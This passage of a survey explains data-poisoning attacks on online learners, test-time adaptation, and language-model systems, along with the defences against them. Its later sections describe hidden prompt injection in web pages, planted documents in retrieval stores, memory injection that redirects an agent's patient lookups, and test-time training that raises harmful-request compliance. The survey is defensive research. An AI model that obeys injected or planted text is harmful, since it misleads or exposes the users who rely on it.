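Here w_t is the classifier's weights after t examples, and f measures the harm those weights do, for instance their error rate. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, which fits the case of a company that trains on a stream and then releases a frozen model. A fully online attacker wants errors throughout training, which fits a model that answers queries while it learns, such as a spam filter in use.

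When an attacker poisons a stream rather than a fixed dataset, the timing of the changes matters as well as their content. An altered example affects every later version of the model, but later examples partly undo its effect. Wang and Chaudhuri ran their attacks on streams of 400 examples, including spam data and images of handwritten digits. If the classifier's step size was constant or shrank slowly, the most effective semi-online attacks changed examples near the end of the stream, when the classifier had little time left to recover. Fully online attacks tended to concentrate on the beginning, although on the image data some spread their changes more widely.

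A fully online attacker also has to keep the damage from fading. Wang and Chaudhuri's Teach-and-Reinforce attack uses part of its budget on the first examples and spaces the rest evenly along the stream. It was the most effective attack overall for the fully online goal. The semi-online goal was generally easier, probably because the final model depends heavily on a relatively small number of examples.

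Wang and Chaudhuri also found that classifiers were more vulnerable when their step size shrank quickly, whereas shrinking steps protected the version of the centroid detector that never forgets. Shrinking steps preserve whatever a model learned early, so they help only if the early data were clean. The centroid detector had already averaged 100 clean points before the attack, so even the first attack point had a weight of only about 1%. In most of the fast-shrinking classifier runs, the step size fell from about 0.25 at the start to about 0.0006 at the end. An attacker who could change the first few examples did so while the steps were large, and the later honest examples then had too little effect to repair the damage.

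Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, any defences, and the entire stream in advance, including the order of the examples. This is reasonable for studying the worst case, but a spammer doesn't know what mail other people will send.

### Attackers who have to guess what comes next

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker without this knowledge of the future. The attacker sees each example as it arrives, remembers the earlier ones, and knows the current model and its update rule. The attacker can alter the current example before the model learns from it, but doesn't know what will come next or what distribution it will come from.

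They treat the attack as a problem in optimal control, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system at the lowest cost. At each step the attacker pays

λ · (distance of the model from where the attacker wants it) + (size of the alteration)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the first term. The aim is to keep the total low over time, with costs in the distant future counting for less. Large alterations are expensive, perhaps because they are easier to notice, but a large alteration now may save many small ones later.

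The attacker can't calculate the best plan without knowing which examples will come next, so one method simulates them from the examples seen so far. The attacker plans a series of alterations for this simulated future, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next real example arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control and use it in cars and chemical plants.

In a small test, the data formed two clusters centred at −1 and +1. The model tracked two cluster centres, starting from −2 and +2, and would normally have moved them inwards. The attacker wanted them at −3 and +3 instead.

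| Attacker | Total cost after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead using past data | 1,265 |
| Knows the entire future | 1,256 |

The attacker who planned ahead without knowing the future did less than 1% worse than the one who knew it. The planner made large alterations at first and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. The attacker who looked at one step at a time never judged those large early changes worthwhile, and barely moved the model. The results were similar on real data. In seven of the ten tests, the planner looked 80 steps ahead and matched the attacker who knew the future. In the other three, the researchers limited the planner to 20 steps to save computing time, and it did worse.

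Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker can lose by guessing the distribution wrongly. The limit is so loose that, with the discount they used in their experiments, it is useful only if the attacker's estimate is already almost perfect. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

A more important reservation is that the examples in these tests all came from a fixed distribution, so past data were an excellent guide to future data. Operators use online learning largely because their data change, and a planner that relies on last month's mail would presumably do worse when this month's mail is different. It is hard to tell from these tests how much worse it would do.

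### A thousand quiet updates, then a collapse

In the attacks described so far, the damage builds up gradually, so an operator who measures accuracy has some chance to stop it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, found a way for an attacker to delay nearly all of the damage until a single update.

They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 updates, then fed it altered batches of 100 images for the next 1,000 updates. During this time, its accuracy stayed in a range that an operator might consider normal. The next batch, which was unaltered, reduced its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update. A conventional poisoned batch given to a similar model without this preparation reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

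An unaltered batch can do this because of how gradient descent works. A training step lowers the loss on the current batch, and its effect on other images depends on whether the two gradients point the same way. For a small step of size β,

change in loss on other images ≈ −β · (gradient on other images) · (gradient on the batch)

where the dot between the gradients is a dot product. Normally the product is positive, and learning from one batch of images helps with others. During the quiet phase, the attacker chooses alterations that make the product strongly negative for one particular batch, the trigger batch, while keeping the loss on other images about the same. When the model finally trains on the trigger batch, a step that helps with those 100 images ruins its performance on nearly everything else.

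The trigger batch contains only untampered images, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong. It would not have harmed a model that had skipped the quiet phase, so the poison is in the thousand earlier batches. An investigator who looked only at the last input before the collapse would blame the wrong data.

The attack requires a lot of access. The attacker has to know the model's current parameters, alter many batches in a row, and know the trigger batch in advance. Pang and colleagues argue that some of this access is realistic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send a central server their updates instead of the data. The server routinely gives participants the current model, and an update is a long list of numbers that a person can't inspect by eye as they could a photo.

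This result also means that the false-alarm rule is less useful outside the centroid detector. In that detector, moving the ball far enough to help the attacker leaves honest points outside it, so false alarms are a fair measure of how far the model has moved. A neural network can change in far more ways, and some of them barely affect accuracy but make the next update dangerous. The exact accuracy figures come from a 2021 experiment with a small network and may not hold for much larger models.

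### Why accuracy can fall suddenly when the model moves slowly

Even a steady attack can produce a sudden collapse. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied attackers who change the labels in a stream and leave the inputs alone. They used a teacher-student model, a standard device in the theory of learning. A "teacher" function supplies the correct labels, and a "student" of the same form learns from them. The attacker sits between the two and mixes each correct label with the label the attacker would prefer:

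label the student sees = (1 − a) · correct label + a · attacker's label

With a = 0 the attacker does nothing, and with a = 1 the student sees only the attacker's labels. Changing labels incurs a penalty, C. Like Zhang and colleagues' attacker, this one tries to minimise the long-run total of C and the student's remaining distance from the attacker's goal.

The mathematics is short for a linear student that learns from very large batches. The student settles a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the attacker's goal, so the attacker has to minimise C·a² + (1 − a)². The best choice is

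a = 1 / (1 + C)

As C falls, the student's weights move smoothly toward the attacker's, but its accuracy changes abruptly. If the attacker wants the student to get everything backwards, the attacker's weights are the teacher's with the signs reversed, and the student ends up with the teacher's weights multiplied by 1 − 2a. At C = 1.5, a is 0.4 and the multiplier is 0.2, so the student is much less confident than it should be but still classifies everything correctly. At C = 0.5, the multiplier is about −0.33, and the student gets everything wrong. The switch happens at C = 1, where the student's weights are halfway between the teacher's and the attacker's.

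A monitor that counted only right and wrong answers would report perfect accuracy until that point. The student's confidence would have been a better warning, since it falls throughout the approach to that point. With smaller batches, the student's weights fluctuate and the collapse is less abrupt. Margiotta and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments on handwritten digits and photos of cats and dogs, including some with larger image networks in which only the last layer kept learning.

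Small batches also help an attacker who has to apply the same a to every label in a batch. With C = 1, this attacker moves the student 50% of the way with very large batches, about 55% with batches of ten, and 75% when the student learns from one example at a time. With single examples, the attacker can change a label a lot where that is worthwhile and leave the others alone. If the attacker can choose a different a for each label, small batches give no extra advantage, because even large batches offer no protection.

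Clean data pull the student back, as honest traffic did with the centroid detector. If the attacker controls only a share ρ of the labels in large batches, C effectively rises to C/ρ. A determined attacker with very few labels can still do unlimited damage, because the linear analysis sets no limit on a. A real spam filter's labels are limited, since a message cannot be marked as five times spam. If a can't exceed 1, the same equations imply that the student moves at most a fraction ρ of the way to the attacker's target, and that the attacker needs more than half the labels to reverse the student's predictions. In both models, then, firmly limiting the attacker requires a limit on what each input can do as well as on how many inputs the attacker controls.

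Margiotta and colleagues report that greedy attacks, which look only one step ahead, did almost as well as attacks that knew the future, but Zhang and colleagues had found greedy attacks nearly useless. Much of this disagreement comes from the meaning of "greedy." Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker multiplies the harm one step ahead by a large factor, 50 in their linear experiments, to stand in for all later harm. An attacker evidently doesn't need to plan far ahead if something else, such as this factor, makes early effort seem worthwhile.

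### What each attacker has to see and change

These studies make quite different demands on the attacker, which matters more for judging a real system than any single accuracy figure.

| Study | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | The current model; no future data | Adds new points |
| Huang and colleagues, locally informed attacker | Current traffic at one entry point | Adds traffic on one route |
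| Wang and Chaudhuri | The entire stream, past and future | Alters up to K examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | The current model and the stream so far | Alters any example as it arrives, at a price |
| Pang and colleagues | The current model, and the trigger batch in advance | Alters a long series of batches or updates |
| Margiotta and colleagues, greedy attacker | The current model and the stream so far | Alters labels, at a price |

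The attacks on the centroid and network detectors are the oldest and simplest, and they only require adding inputs, which is all that most outsiders can do. An attacker who wanted to alter examples that others have sent would need to control part of the update path, such as a hacked sensor or the service that supplies the labels.

The evidence about knowledge of the future is more worrying, because attackers did almost as well without it, even though it seems the least realistic of these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues' attacker did less than 1% worse without it in the two-cluster test, and Margiotta and colleagues' attacker also lost little. Knowledge of the current model is harder to do without, but an outsider can estimate a simple mean by watching traffic, and a participant in federated learning receives the model from the server.

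## Models that adapt to the inputs they are classifying

A spam filter usually classifies a message before learning from it. In test-time adaptation, a model can instead adjust part of itself on a group of unlabelled inputs and then classify those same inputs. The whole update can happen before the model returns its classifications, which leaves no time for anyone to inspect the data.

Like retraining, adapting to the inputs is meant to cope with drift, but it works immediately and without labels. A network trained on clear photos of road signs makes more mistakes in snow, and a car can't wait for someone to label the snowy photos. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy gains from adaptation of more than 12 percentage points on ImageNet-C, a set of photos degraded by effects such as noise, snow and fog.

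### From a batch of images to predictions

Most of the methods that researchers have attacked rely on batch normalisation, a type of layer found in many image networks. The layer takes a feature, a number the network has computed from each image, and rescales it:

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, γ and β are learned parameters, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A frozen network uses the μ and σ² stored during training. If snow shifts a feature in every image, the stored values no longer match the data.

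An adapting network handles this in four steps:

1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives, often 200 at a time.
2. Each normalisation layer recomputes μ and σ² from the batch. Some methods adapt nothing else.
3. Other methods also adjust γ and β, usually by a single gradient step, to lower a loss that needs no labels.
4. The network classifies the images.

*Tent* (2020), a standard method of the second kind, uses the entropy of the model's predictions as its loss, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. A 60/40 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Lowering the entropy therefore makes the model more confident in the class it already ranks highest, even if that class is wrong.

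The last two steps don't always come in this order. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) explains that Tent saves time by classifying each batch with the γ and β left over from the previous one. A batch's new μ and σ² therefore affect how that batch is classified, but its new γ and β only take effect from the next batch.

### How one image changes the answer for another

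Suppose a batch has five images and the network uses one feature. Four images come from ordinary users and have feature values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The fifth comes from an attacker. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the network classifies an image as "stop sign" if its normalised value is positive. That label is correct for the images at 6 and 8.

If the attacker's image has a value of 5, the batch has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Replacing it with an image whose value is 30 raises the mean to 10 and the variance to 104.

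| User's image | Normalised value, attacker's image at 5 | Normalised value, attacker's image at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.78 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.59 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 1.5 | −0.20 |

The network now misses both stop signs, even though nobody altered those images. A frozen network with a stored mean of 5 and variance of 4 would have classified all four correctly, no matter how extreme the fifth image was.

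In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove that a single malicious value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes. If m of n values lie a distance L above the honest mean, the batch mean shifts by mL/n. For example, one value in a batch of five that lies 25 above the honest mean shifts the batch mean by 1 × 25 / 5 = 5. Real attackers choose pixels rather than features, and pixels have a limited range, but the distortion can build up across the dozens of normalisation layers in a deep network. Park and colleagues found that malicious images resembled honest ones in the early layers and became outliers in the later ones.

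### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack exploits this weakness and has three versions. The targeted version makes the model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. The indiscriminate version raises the error rate on all the benign images in the batch. The stealthy version makes the model misclassify the chosen image but keeps its accuracy on the others.

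The attacker knows the model's parameters just before the model adapts and can read, but not change, the benign images in the batch. A malicious insider could have this access. The attacker has no access to the training data and, in most of the experiments, doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses.

In principle, optimising the images is a two-level problem, like ordinary poisoning. But adaptation takes only one small gradient step, so Wu and colleagues ignored the change in γ and β and optimised the images against the recomputed means and variances alone. The full calculation took about ten times as long and usually changed the success rate by less than a percentage point.

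Targeted attacks were tested on ImageNet-C and on similarly degraded versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each batch held 200 images, and each range below covers six adaptation methods.

| Dataset | Malicious share of the batch | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 26–47% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | almost 100% |
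| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 93–99% |

In the indiscriminate version, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on benign ImageNet-C images from 48% to 79% for a method that only recomputes means and variances. The stealthy version succeeded more than 75% of the time on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about 2 points. The main tests put no limits on how the malicious images looked. When each pixel was changed by at most 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale to disguise them, 32 malicious images were still enough for nearly every targeted attack on ImageNet-C to succeed.

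Wu and colleagues argue that their attack is neither evasion, because the attacker does not alter the victims' images, nor poisoning, which in their view requires access to training data that the attacker lacks.

They are right about evasion, but they exclude poisoning because they define it by where the data come from. If it is defined by where the harm falls, this attack is poisoning, because the attacker's images change the numbers the model applies to other people's images. Those images arrive together with the attacker's, but the model classifies them after the numbers have changed.

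Calling this attack evasion would hide the fact that one user's input can spoil another's answer, even though users send separate images and receive separate answers. The term does fit the mathematics of methods that only recompute means and variances. If a recomputed mean isn't counted as a parameter, the network is a fixed function of 200 images, and the attacker has altered part of its input.

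### Adaptation that resets and adaptation that carries over

How long the damage lasts depends on what the model keeps between batches. A method that only recomputes means and variances discards them after each batch, so malicious images affect only the batch that contains them. Tent keeps its adjusted γ and β, so changes caused by an attacker's images carry over to later batches.

Test-time training has an offline and an online version. Both rotate each incoming image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and train part of the network to recognise the rotation before classifying the image. The offline version returns to the original parameters for every image, while the online version keeps the changes made for earlier images. Cong and colleagues attacked the online version, which is much more accurate in normal use. Ten poisoned images reduced its accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The attacker could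 not see the model's parameters or outputs, but knew enough about its training data to build a surrogate model.

| What the model does | Whose answers an altered input can spoil | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to one input, then resets | The sender's own | Evasion |
| Adapts to a batch, then resets | Anyone's in the same batch | Poisoning that lasts for one batch |
| Carries its changes over | Anyone's, in later batches too | Poisoning that may last until the operator restores the model |

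In the first row, the parameters do change, but only for the input that caused the change. The original model is used for everyone else. The system follows a fixed procedure of adapting and then answering, and the attacker has found an input on which that procedure fails. Wu and colleagues note that methods of this kind escape their attack but usually perform worse than those that use a whole batch.

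Park and colleagues compared attacks on a single batch with attacks on every batch, which gives some idea of how much the carry-over matters. On CIFAR-10-C, with 20% malicious images, attacking every batch raised Tent's error rate on honest images from 28% to 36%. Some difference between the two tests other than accumulated damage must have contributed, because the error rate of the method that keeps nothing between batches also rose, from 31% to 35%. For targeted attacks on Tent, the success rate hardly changed (72% and 74%). An attacker who wants to change one answer apparently gains little from earlier batches, because the current batch's mean and variance are enough.

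### Attackers who cannot see other people's inputs

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that the early studies exaggerated the danger. Wu and colleagues' attacker knows the model's current parameters and can read other users' images, but an outsider would not normally have that access when the model keeps changing on someone else's server. Cong and colleagues' attacker sends all the poisoned images before adaptation begins, which an outsider would not normally be able to do either. Su and colleagues also object to attacks that query the model repeatedly to perfect one image, because the service might notice and each query changes the model.

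Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's design and its original parameters, which are public for many models. The attacker sends images during normal operation, sees only the model's answers to those images, and uses them to keep a surrogate model close to the real one. Su and colleagues adapted the two earlier attacks to these conditions and added two new ones. One creates images that leave the model unsure among several wrong labels, which produces large updates. The other creates images that the model confidently gets wrong, spread evenly over the classes.

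The table shows error rates on honest CIFAR-10-C images for three adaptation methods. CoTTA and ROID are newer and more cautious than Tent.

| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | Stronger of Su and colleagues' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

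Under these rules, the earlier attacks barely affected the newer methods, and even the stronger attacks raised their error rates by less than 3 points. Tent remained very vulnerable, and the best attack made it much worse than the network without any adaptation, which had an error rate of 43.8%. CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all of their advantage over the unadapted network.

These figures don't refute the high success rates that Wu and colleagues reported, because Su and colleagues measured general error rather than targeted misclassification, and used a different network and more severely degraded images. They also wanted to measure damage from the parameter updates, and think that images tailored to the current batch's mean and variance lead to overestimates. That view is reasonable for studying lasting damage, but a user whose image shares a batch with the attacker's can be harmed whether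 or not the damage lasts.

More recent work shows that some of the threat remains even without the access that earlier attacks assumed. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), Nguyen and Nguyen assume an attacker who knows the original model but not the adaptation method or anybody else's inputs. The attacker's images make the adapting model give a chosen label to any image that carries a trigger, such as a patch stuck on an object that a victim's camera will photograph. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time. It also left the overall mix of predicted labels close to normal, which makes it harder to notice for an operator who has no correct labels to measure accuracy against.

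This behaves like a backdoor, except that the attacker manipulates the test batch instead of the original training data. The attacker's images and the triggered image must be in the same batch, which an outsider may find hard to arrange on a busy service.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to stop using the batch's own mean and variance, but this removes most of the benefit of adapting. Wu and colleagues instead blended the stored values with the batch's values, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In the five-image example, this produces a mean of 7 and a variance of 44. The image at 8, with a normalised value of 0.15, is again classified as a stop sign, but the network still misclassifies the one at 6. On ImageNet-C, with 10% malicious images, combining blending with an adversarially trained network reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to about 20%. Wu and colleagues also used only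 stored values in the last few layers, where the attack distorts the statistics most. They warn that an attacker with more images could still succeed.

Park and colleagues replaced the mean with the median, which an attacker cannot move beyond the range of the honest values without controlling at least half of all the values. In the example, the median is 6, so the image at 8 stays positive and the one at 6 is exactly on the boundary. The malicious values still inflate the variance, because the method averages the squared distances from the median. Even so, on ImageNet-C with 10% malicious images, the success rate of targeted attacks on the simplest method fell from 97.78% to 0.36%. The error rate without an attack rose from 66.62% to 69.55%.

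Another approach is to average over time. Park and colleagues tested a version that keeps 80% of the previous mean and takes 20% from the current batch. In the example, the attacked batch would move a stored mean of 5 to 6 instead of 10. After one clean batch with a mean of 5, the stored mean would still be 5.8, and after another it would be 5.64. Averaging therefore protects the current batch but carries a little of the attack into later ones.

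Against damage through parameter updates, Su and colleagues added defences to simple entropy minimisation one at a time.

| Defences in use | Error rate, confident wrong answers | Error rate, uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Skip inputs with uncertain predictions | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Also require consistent answers on altered copies of an image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Also let a slowly changing copy of the model guide the updates | 20.2% | 19.8% |

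Skipping uncertain inputs works much better against the attack that relies on uncertainty than against others. Park and colleagues observed the same weakness in this type of filter. Their malicious images tended to produce confident predictions, and made up at least 15% of the images that passed the filters, compared with 20% before filtering. Cong and colleagues found none of their four defences effective, including adversarial training. Their results may differ from Wu and colleagues' because Wu and colleagues mainly tested adversarially trained networks on methods that only recompute means and variances, while Cong and colleagues also attacked learned parameters.

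### Language models that update while they answer

Some language models now update their weights using the text they are processing. By contrast, keeping earlier messages or documents in the context window does not change the weights. As with image networks, the consequences depend on how long the changes last.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studies models that take a few training steps before each answer and then reset. When the models trained only on the user's undisguised request, the share of harmful requests they complied with at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average, though the two largest models hardly changed. The increase required no specially crafted input, so it reveals a weakness in the procedure itself. When the user could also supply a few training examples, the average reached 95%. Those examples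 are poison by the usual test, since they change how the model treats a separate request, but the reset limits the effect to the attacker's own answer.

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chat service that trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model, on each message the user sends and keeps the changes until the session ends. They sent the same series of messages, each leading up to a harmful request, to an updating model and a frozen one. This is close to the comparison needed to apply the definition of poisoning. Across four models, updating raised the rate of compliance with the final request by 13 percentage points on average, or by 22 points when one success in ten tries counted as compliance. Most of the increase disappeared when the service answered the same messages but trained on other text.

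Conversation history also affects the answer, so Feng and colleagues separated its effect from the adapter's in one model. They took the history from the frozen session and varied only the adapter, then removed the history.

| What the model had when it received the final request | Complied at the first attempt | Complied at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Neither history nor adapted weights | 1% | 5% |
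| Adapted weights only | 8% | 35% |
| History only | 59% | 67% |
| Both | 66% | 71% |

Most of the attack's effect came from the conversation history, which can also be used to attack a frozen model. The adapted weights made a smaller but real contribution. Because the service discards the adapter after the session, this poisoning affects only the attacker's own conversation. If users shared one adapter, it could affect other users' conversations too.

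Feng and colleagues report that a separate model that screened each message flagged all 100 attack sessions before the final request. They give no figures for ordinary conversations, so it is unclear how many of those the screen would interrupt. A detector that looked for suspicious changes in the model, instead of screening the messages, missed every successful attack on the model they tested.

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, reports damage to a model's answers to other people's questions. They studied a method in which a model answers each question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains itself to give that answer more often. The changes carry over from one question to the next. The researchers mixed harmful requests into a stream of competition mathematics problems, six for every ten problems.

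The models mostly became more likely to refuse harmful requests, because refusal was already their most common response. But they also became worse at mathematics than models that had adapted without the added requests. One small model's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.3% with one set of requests, and another's fell from 14% to zero with a different set. An operator who monitored only safety would have seen an improvement. Khattar and colleagues also added ordinary, harmless instructions to the stream. These too reduced the improvement in mathematics from adaptation, and they made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, so this kind of adaptation can go wrong without an attacker.

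## Language models that remember without changing their weights

Most deployed language models keep their weights fixed while people use them. They can still act on text from weeks ago, because the software around the model stores it and puts it back into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. An attacker who gets a sentence into the stored text can change later answers without changing the weights. Whether this is poisoning depends on whether "the model updates" has to mean that its weights change.

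Text sent to a language model can end up in four places. In the table, "agent" means a language model that can also take actions, such as browsing the web or sending email.

| Where the text goes | What persists | Whose answers it can change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The text, which the model rereads at every turn | Those of the person in the conversation | Until the conversation ends |
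| A retrieval store, which the system searches before answering | A document | Those of anyone whose question brings it up | Until someone removes the document |
| An agent's memory | A note or a record of a past task | One user's, or everyone's if users share the memory | Until someone deletes the entry or the agent overwrites it |
| Training data | Changed parameters | Those of everyone who uses the new model | Until the operator restores or retrains the model |

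Only the last of these changes the weights.

### How a frozen model learns from its prompt

Suppose a prompt contains a dozen emails, each followed by "green" if it is spam and "blue" if it is legitimate, then one unlabelled email. A language model will often give the right colour for the last email, although nobody trained it on this colour code. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as learning from examples in the input without any explicit parameter update. If an attacker swaps the colours in the examples, the model may well get the last email wrong.

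Language models acquire this ability through ordinary training. A model predicts the next word better if it can pick up patterns from earlier in the passage, so training favours weights that do this. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) describes the result as learning on two time scales, slowly in the weights and quickly within a prompt. In its experiments, small models learned weights that carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. *Context Collapse* also covers a rival explanation, that the model uses the examples to infer which task it has been given. Under both explanations, training gives the model a procedure for learning from the data in its prompt.

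Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that seems to erase the difference between reading a prompt and updating a model. In a language model, an attention layer gathers information from the earlier text into a list of numbers, and the next layer multiplies that list by its weights W. Let a be the list the attention layer produces without the earlier text and a′ the list it produces with it. Define

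ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so a model with slightly different weights and no earlier text would give exactly the same output. For example, if W is a single row of weights (2, −1), with a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 3), the earlier text changes the output from 2 to −1. The formula gives ΔW = (−3, 0), and the altered weights (−1, −1) produce −1 from a alone.

This is a poor reason to call every prompt an update. As Dherin and colleagues stress, the model never computes or stores ΔW. The formula also gives a different ΔW for each question, so there is no single set of new weights that could affect other people. And the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. If such a change counted as training, every input to a language model would be training data, and no attack on the model could be evasion.

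### Instructions hidden in a page

Prompt injection uses text to make a language model depart from what its developer or user wanted. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in material that somebody else will give the model. This works because the models don't distinguish instructions from other text, according to *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In one of the guide's examples, an attacker writes in white letters on a white web page that any summary should ask the reader for an email address. When a visitor asks a chatbot to summarise the page, the summary includes the request.

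Alt and colleagues classify both forms as evasion. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) lists prompt injection, poisoning and evasion as separate classes. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) uses "poisoning" for altered examples inside a prompt, though it acknowledges that the parameters stay the same. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* uses the word the same way and describes such an attack that lowered in-context accuracy by up to 10% on models including GPT-4.

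If the system keeps nothing after the conversation ends, the attack is better described as evasion. The model receives the visitor's request and the page together as one input, and the attack corrupts the answer to that input. This is an unusual kind of evasion because the victim submits the altered input. The page stays online and can affect later visitors, but each visit is a new attack on an unchanged system.

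### Documents planted in a retrieval store

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for the few that best match a question and copies them into the prompt. This lets a company keep a chatbot's knowledge current without retraining the model, but it also gives anyone who can add a document a way to influence the answers.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) treats the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then searches for texts that will make the model give that answer. Five planted texts per question, in a store of millions, produced the false answer 90% of the time. Five texts are at most 0.0005% of a store that size. Similarly, 250 documents in a language model's training data were enough to plant a backdoor.

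The explanation here is simpler, because the model never reads most of the store. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. If a system retrieves five texts, the attacker needs three of them to be planted, however many documents the store contains. The same paper notes that planted text can also change the answers to questions related to the one the attacker targeted.

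The person who asks the question hasn't altered anything, and may ask it months after the attacker has gone. The attack doesn't change the weights. If the operator finds and deletes the planted texts, the next person to ask should get the original answer.

### Records planted in an agent's memory

An attacker may not need permission to add documents to a system that writes its own. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that save each question along with the reasoning they used to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records from a memory shared by all users and uses them as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who can ask questions and read the replies but can't edit the memory directly or change other users' questions.

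In the medical version of the MINJA attack, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks about A and adds a claim that A's data are now saved under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the whole exchange to memory. The attacker then asks again with a slightly shorter claim, and the agent fills in the missing part from the record it has just saved. After several rounds, the memory contains an ordinary-looking question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent retrieves this record and copies its reasoning.

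Across three agents and four datasets, an average of 98.2% of the attacker's questions and 76.8% of the victims' later questions produced the malicious reasoning. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57% for patient records in one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent. Like the spammer's padded email, the attacker's question must fool the system when it arrives to leave behind something that harms other people.

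Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found the attack much less reliable when the memory already held relevant, correct records. The memory started with six such records, two of them about the victim patient.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, empty memory | Attacks that succeeded, six correct records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
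| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

This was a small test, with one pair of patients and only two attack questions per trial, where Dong and colleagues usually sent 15. But it included correct records about the victim. Dong and colleagues had mixed in up to 100 questions from other users, but none mentioned the victim. On the hospital database where the attack was weakest, increasing these questions from 25 to 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, while on the other two datasets it stayed above 80%. Correct records about the victim probably protect better because they compete directly for places in the prompt, as correct documents do in a retrieval store.

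A larger memory helps too. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that a memory of 1,000 entries diluted MINJA's effect by a factor of 4.6. The same memory gave no protection against AgentPoison, an attack in which the victim's question contains a trigger phrase tuned to retrieve the planted record. AgentPoison is a backdoor in every respect except that it doesn't involve training the model. It also requires more access than MINJA, since the attacker has to write to the memory directly and get the trigger into other people's questions.

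### Notes that an agent takes from a web page

Many assistants keep a separate memory for each user, which protects users from one another but not from what the assistant reads for them. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 tasks in which a document, email or web page contained malicious text. They checked whether the agent saved the attacker's message, then opened a new session and asked a related question.

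| Agent | Saved the attacker's message | Acted on it later, if saved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% |

A complete attack needs both steps, so its overall rate is the product of the two rates. Averaged across the types of attack, this is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that, in another experiment, the rate at which saved text took effect was not the success rate of the whole attack.

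Both agents ran on the same language model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves notes more readily and loads them into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent searches its memory. A security assessment of the model alone would have missed most of what determines whether these attacks work.

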